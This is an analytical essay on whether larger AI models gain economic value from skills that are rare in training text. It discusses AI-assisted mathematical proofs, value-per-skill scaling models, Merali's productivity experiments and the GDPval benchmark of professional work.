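Recall of obscure papers is a poor explanation for this proof, because specialists had spent years on the problem and knew the existing codes and exactly where they failed. The new code builds on an old one, as most new mathematics does, but adds the missing part.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about a million.

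Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein ran it through Lean and a second, independently written checker, and neither found an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines.

Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, but 76,000 lines is still a very long argument. Without feedback, a model that got each line right 99.99% of the time would complete it correctly only about once in 2,000 attempts. Lean makes the task more manageable by identifying faulty steps, which the model can then repair. The proof is evidence that Claude can complete a very long argument with the help of a checker, and weaker evidence that its individual steps are extremely reliable.

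Broad knowledge also mattered. Alpöge says the argument descends from Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about a different kind of number system. Extending that proof required advanced techniques that Alpöge admits he has little mastery of, and Claude supplied much of the technical skill. Alpöge had guided the work to the right setting, using ideas from a simpler problem, one of them new. Claude then proposed repeating one construction about √X times when studying primes up to X, a step Alpöge found astonishing.

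Tao had said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere in mathematics. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still left thirteen of the intermediate claims for later.

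### How much came from pretraining

New constructions and long arguments take more than recalling obscure facts, but they could still depend on skills that are rare in the training text. Research mathematics is both hard and a tiny share of what people write. If a model learns to do it only at larger scale, the cause could be rarity or difficulty, and these results don't show which.

These results are also weak evidence of how widely the skills apply. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem during a test on a collection of Erdős problems, and in October the company released 706 results at once. Successes chosen from long lists don't show how often the models fail. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems much better at some types of mathematics than others. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

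The contribution of larger pretraining is unknown, because these systems also relied on reinforcement learning and long computation at answer time. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning model, without special training for mathematics or extra software to direct its search. Even with the largest token budget OpenAI tested, the model solved the problem only about half the time. In November, a startup announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, found with an internal Claude model and the startup's own research software. Aaronson doesn't know how much the software contributed.

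Some results did not need an unreleased model. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that the already public GPT-5.5 could also disprove the unit distance conjecture if given a small hint. GPT-5.5 could evidently carry out the argument once it had the right approach. A hint that settles three yes-or-no choices a model would otherwise make at random makes the model succeed eight times as often. The internal model's advantage may therefore have been mostly in choosing that approach. But OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so this doesn't show that a smaller one would have been enough.

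Later public models needed even less help. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open for more than half a century, after OpenAI told it not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In August, OpenAI's Astra solved several problems that had been open for at least ten years. The cost comes from a Slashdot headline, *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, and may cover only running the model, not the far larger cost of training it.

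OpenAI measured how the success rate on the unit distance problem changes with the amount of computation used at answer time. To measure the effect of pretraining scale, it would have to take models pretrained at different scales, give them the same later training and token budget, and test them on problems first solved after their training data cutoff.

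## Whether skills rare in text are the ones that pay

Proving an open problem in mathematics shows that a model can do something hard, but few open problems have solutions that anyone would pay for. A skill's effect on pretraining loss depends on how often it helps predict text, while its price depends on how many people need it and how few can supply it. If skills that are rare in text tend to command high prices, each increase in model size could add as much value as the last, even as the improvements in loss get smaller.

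### What each tranche is worth

Rank all skills by how often they help to predict text, as in the quantization model, and let the value of the k-th skill fall as k^(−γ). Value here means what the skill is worth in a year to everyone who uses it. A model that goes from 1,000 skills to 10,000 gains 9,000, and one that continues to 100,000 gains another 90,000. The second tranche contains ten times as many skills, each worth 10^(−γ) times as much as its counterpart in the first. Compared with the first tranche, the second is therefore worth

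10 · 10^(−γ) = 10^(1−γ)

times as much.

If people needed each skill as often as it comes up in text, and every use were worth the same, a skill's value would fall exactly as fast as its frequency. With α = 0.34, γ would then be 1.34, and each tranche would be worth 46% of the one before, the same rate at which the reductions in loss shrink. If rarer skills are worth more per use, γ is lower.

| γ | Value per use of a skill ten times further down the ranking | Value of each tenfold extension of the list, relative to the one before | Value of each tenfold increase in compute, relative to the one before |
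|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | the same | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2.2 times as much | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 times as much | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that compute is split evenly between parameters and data and that parameters limit the number of skills, so ten times the compute multiplies that number by only 3.2.

A skill ten times further down the ranking is 22 times as rare, and to keep value constant it has to be worth 2.2 times as much per use. This requirement compounds, so after three tenfold extensions of the list, a use has to be worth more than ten times as much.

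Each tenfold extension of the list also costs more than the last, even when it adds the same value. It takes ten times the parameters and, if the training text grows in proportion, about 100 times the compute. Even at γ = 0.8, a developer would pay 100 times as much for 1.6 times the value. That can be profitable if the value far exceeds the cost at first, but only for a limited number of extensions.

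### High stakes and scarce expertise

Specialist medicine is perhaps the best example of knowledge that is rare in text but valuable. Most doctors never see a patient with a given rare disease, and little text describes it. But there are thousands of such diseases, and together they affect hundreds of millions of people. Recognizing one can spare a patient years of wrong treatment, so the knowledge is worth far more per use than advice about a cold.

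Law and engineering have similar cases. Only a few dozen companies may ever rely on a particular clause in a tax treaty, but a lawyer who knows it could save one of them millions. An engineer who knows which steels become brittle when exposed to hydrogen can prevent a pipeline from cracking.

Wages provide some evidence that scarce knowledge pays. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains differences in pay by how much expertise a job's tasks require and how scarce that expertise is. An earlier lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024), compares crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult can quickly learn to be a crossing guard, while a controller needs long training. Median earnings in the United States are $36,370 for crossing guards and $137,380 for controllers.

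If pay measured what each use of a skill is worth, this pay ratio of 3.8 would keep the value of a tranche constant for fewer than two tenfold extensions of the list. Differences in hourly pay alone are therefore unlikely to sustain the value of the tail for long. Differences in the stakes of individual cases could sustain it, because stakes vary much more than wages do.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from specialized sectors where the strongest models bring a high return. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, built a test around eleven fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the test came out. The score shows that models still have a lot to learn in these fields, but it doesn't test the revenue forecast, which is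 a judgement about future customers. The fields also include software engineering, which is common in text.

### Rare text without buyers

Autor and Thompson's account is about skills that few workers have, which are different from skills rarely used in text. Few people would pay for a translation from Tocharian, a dead language of Central Asia, even though hardly anyone can read it. Much of what is rare in text is even less useful, such as the locations of minor hills in Li's test of obscure facts.

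Trivia lowers the value of every tranche, but it changes the trend only if its share grows further down the list. If one skill in ten has a buyer at every level of rarity, γ stays the same. If the share with buyers halves with each tenfold extension of the list, γ rises by 0.3. Each tranche that would have been worth 1.6 times the one before is then worth a fifth less than the one before.

A second problem is that text contains only part of what experts know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for things people know but can't fully put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain why. Other knowledge, such as chipmakers' manufacturing recipes and trading firms' strategies, is proprietary. Its owners could write it down, and often have, but they keep it secret.

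Unwritten knowledge may be worth a great deal because nobody can read about it. But a skill that never appears in the training text has no place in the frequency ranking, so a larger model trained on the same text won't learn it directly. The model could only derive an equivalent from what it has learned.

Developers can buy some of this knowledge. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview partly on private datasets, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks written with 14 specialized data companies. If a developer pays experts to explain their work in writing, a skill that was absent from the training text can become common in it. Models may therefore gain some of the best-paid expertise from purchased data instead of increases in scale.

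### Programming

Programming is the clearest example of a valuable skill that is common in text. A fifth of the documents in Roberts and colleagues' training text contained code, and software developers in the United States typically earn more than $100,000 a year. Software development is also among the occupations with the highest total wages in professional services, according to OpenAI's research on paid work.

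Programming pays well because programmers are in high demand and take years to become good at it. Neither reason has much to do with how often code appears in text. But high demand for a skill can make it common in text. Companies employ millions of programmers, who publish their code and answer each other's questions online.

The same may be true of other paid work. Lawyers, accountants and doctors write a lot, and people write more about common illnesses than rare ones partly because more patients have them. To the extent that text follows demand, the most valuable skills are near the top of the ranking, and models learn them early. That raises γ and leaves less of the value in the tail.

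Programming is a limited counterexample because it includes many skills, some much rarer in text than others. Code that sorts a list is common, but few people have written about the timing faults of a particular factory controller. A company with a stalled production line might pay more for someone who understands those faults than for someone who can sort a list. Total pay for programmers doesn't show how much is for common skills and how much is for rare ones.

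### Whether the scarcity premium survives

When AI supplies a skill cheaply, people can get more use from the skill while spending less on it. Suppose 1,000 people a year each pay $500 for advice on an unusual tax question. If a model then answers it for $1 and 100,000 people a year ask, annual sales fall from $500,000 to $100,000, although many more people get help. A forecast of AI companies' revenue may therefore need a different γ from a forecast of AI's benefit to the public.

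A developer can charge a high price for a skill only while competitors can't supply it. Small models soon catch up with larger ones on reasoning, so a premium for it may not last long. They lag further behind on obscure facts, but search engines already supply those. Some customers don't need the extra skill. In their November review, Kan and colleagues observe that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

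The effect on human experts depends on which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson found that automation raised wages and reduced employment in occupations where it removed the less expert tasks, and did the opposite where it removed expert tasks. If the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify and they can charge more, while work that requires less expertise is open to more people.

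*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but the effects on pay and employment differed. By the same reasoning, a model that drafts routine contracts could raise the pay of lawyers who handle unusual disputes, while a model that can handle the disputes would lower it.

Their evidence covers four decades of US data. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the work, quotes their finding that changes in the expertise an occupation required strongly predicted changes in its wages, regardless of how many tasks were added or removed. But most of that period came before language models, and the automation was largely computers doing routine work. Applying the pattern to software that supplies expert judgement is an extrapolation.

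New kinds of expertise may also replace the ones that AI makes cheap. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that new kinds of work create new areas of expertise that pay more. If that continues, experts will keep earning a wage premium, but for different skills.

### Training compute and professional output

Ali Merali of Yale University has run two randomized experiments on how much professionals produce with models of different scale. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, each with either one of 13 language models or no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale.

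Translators who used a model took 31% less time on average. Ten times as much training compute reduced the time by a further 12.3%, or 51 seconds per text (95% confidence interval about 20 to 82). It also raised grades by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) and earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, by 16.1%.

Equal gains from each tenfold increase in compute would roughly fit γ = 1. But Merali fitted a straight line, which assumes equal gains, and the models spanned little more than a 100-fold range of compute. That is only about two tenfold increases, too few to tell constant gains from gains that shrink by a third each time, as they would if γ = 1.34.

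Random assignment shows that the choice of model caused the differences in output, but it doesn't show that compute caused them, because the models also differed in age, training text and later training.

Ten times the compute cut slower translators' time by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for translators who had been faster than the median on a first text without AI. This suggests that better models reduce the premium for being a fast translator. Merali puts the combined cost of running the models for all the translators at less than a dollar.

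The second experiment, reported in a later paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covered more varied work. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again used 13 models and a control group. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on investment in Greece and analysing the results of a statistical test. Experts graded the work, and participants earned double pay for good grades.

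| Comparison | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | more than 500 |
| Change in time for ten times the compute | −12.3% (p = 0.001) | −6% (p = 0.31) |
| Change in grade for ten times the compute | +0.25 points | none detected |
| Change in time for each year of model progress | not given | −8% (p = 0.04) |

The 6% reduction is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% less time to 6% more, so the experiment can't rule out that compute alone had no effect. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly progress to compute and the rest to better methods, but this split depends on the same uncertain estimate. The yearly trend is better supported, although it combines the effect of compute with the effects of everything else that improved.

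The paper's largest figure also needs care. Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81% after adjusting for profession and task, and by 50% without the adjustment. But the average time per task fell by only 6% to 10%, which could be due to chance. Both results can be true if a few people finished very quickly, because very fast finishers greatly raise average earnings per minute. Merali uses the 81% to project a 20% rise in US productivity over ten years. The same calculation gives about 8% if it uses the reduction in average time instead.

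Gains also differed by type of task. Each year of model progress cut the time spent on analysis and writing tasks by 10.7%. For tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8% and not statistically significant. The participants had only a simple chat interface, so models that can use the tools themselves might do much better.

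When Merali had 11 models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, ten times the compute raised their grades for quality by 0.51 points out of 7. The best models averaged more than 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the work of weak models and made the work of the strongest ones worse, even though a grade of 5 would have earned them a bonus.

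A larger model's extra skill is worth little if the user's edits remove the benefit. This may be more likely with rare knowledge, because a user who has never heard of a rule can't easily judge whether the model applied it correctly. The experiment didn't test that. A company that uses the model's work unedited would avoid the problem.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of paid work. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drawing a stage plan for a touring band. To score a model, another expert in the same occupation compares its work with a human professional's without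 knowing which is which.

Scores have risen quickly. In the first results, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. In updated results on a *GDPval* conference poster, the best model reached about 74% on the same measure. LLM Reference's *GDPval* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 84.9% in April 2026. That figure probably includes ties, but Epoch AI tracks scores with and without ties separately, so scores from different sources may not be comparable. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

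Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a version of the test, ranks more recent models against each other instead of against people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively level. Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than all three, scores 1830.

The published breakdown by occupation covers the 2025 models. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat professionals at software development. Claude also matched or beat professional editors on much of their work. The best models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. They did less well in occupations that depend on long relationships or on working out what a client wants but hasn't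 said.

Missing facts explain few of the models' losses. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons and found factual errors in only 2% to 3% of all samples. Failures to follow instructions, such as leaving out required content, were several times as common. The categories overlap somewhat, since a model may leave out a section because it lacks an expert's knowledge that the document needs one. Still, these figures suggest that knowing more obscure facts would have helped the models less than taking greater care.

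Scores also varied by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Graders may have rewarded attractive layout, but the gap may also reflect differences between occupations, which produce different kinds of file.

GDPval can't show directly whether rare knowledge pays, because it values a task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. An hour on a routine tax return counts as much as an hour on a tax question that arises once in a decade. The median task is worth $147 and the mean is $391, so a minority of tasks account for much of the value. Task times range from 15 minutes to 605 hours and vary far more than wages, so the most valuable tasks are mostly the longest.

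Models did best on tasks under two hours long, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. On this test, much of the value that models had not yet captured in 2025 was therefore in long tasks. Progress on those may depend more on reliability over many steps than on rare knowledge. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out the missing context.

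Even a model that usually does good work saves less time than its score might lead one to expect, because someone has to check the work. A professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. An expert who tried a model once and redid any work that was not better than a professional's would have been slower with GPT-4o than working alone, and 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5. Even a perfect model could make the expert only 3.7 times as fast if review still took 109 minutes, so expertise in checking work could stay scarce for longer than expertise in producing it.

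GDPval omits tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Hong's small study at Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), tested six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. The models may have fallen short partly because they lacked unwritten knowledge about the organization, but a stricter standard could also explain the gap between this result and the scores on GDPval.

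### How to test whether rarity pays

None of these studies relates a model's gains to how often its training text contains the knowledge a task requires. Merali's translation data could provide a first test, because Hindi is much rarer than Spanish on the web, but the published analysis estimates a single effect of compute for all three languages. Separate estimates would show whether Hindi translators gained more from larger models, though the translators and graders also differed between languages.

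A better study would use a family of models with public training text, such as OLMo:

1. Professionals write pairs of tasks that take the same number of steps but require knowledge of different rarity. One pair might be the same commercial lease under English law and under Maltese law.
2. Researchers count how often the training text contains the particular rules each task requires. Counting mentions of the general topic would not be enough, since most pages about Malta don't discuss leases.
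3. Models of several sizes, all trained on the same text, attempt every task. Professionals grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
4. Researchers estimate the annual value of each task by multiplying the number of customers by what each would pay.
5. They add up the value of the tasks that each larger model can do and the next smaller one can't.

If the total stays the same each time the number of skills grows tenfold, γ is 1. The fourth step matters because fewer people need a Maltese lease, so the fee would have to be high enough to make up for having fewer clients. The tasks would also have to be a representative sample of paid work, since researchers who picked only lucrative specialties would find rare skills valuable even if most of them had no buyers.

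Varying the number of steps separately would distinguish rare tasks from hard ones. Repeating the tests with a search engine would show how much of the gain requires knowledge stored in the model. The main drawback is that the largest OLMo models have only 32 billion parameters, so the study might miss specialist work that only frontier models can do. A frontier developer could run the same study on its own models, because it knows what text they trained on.
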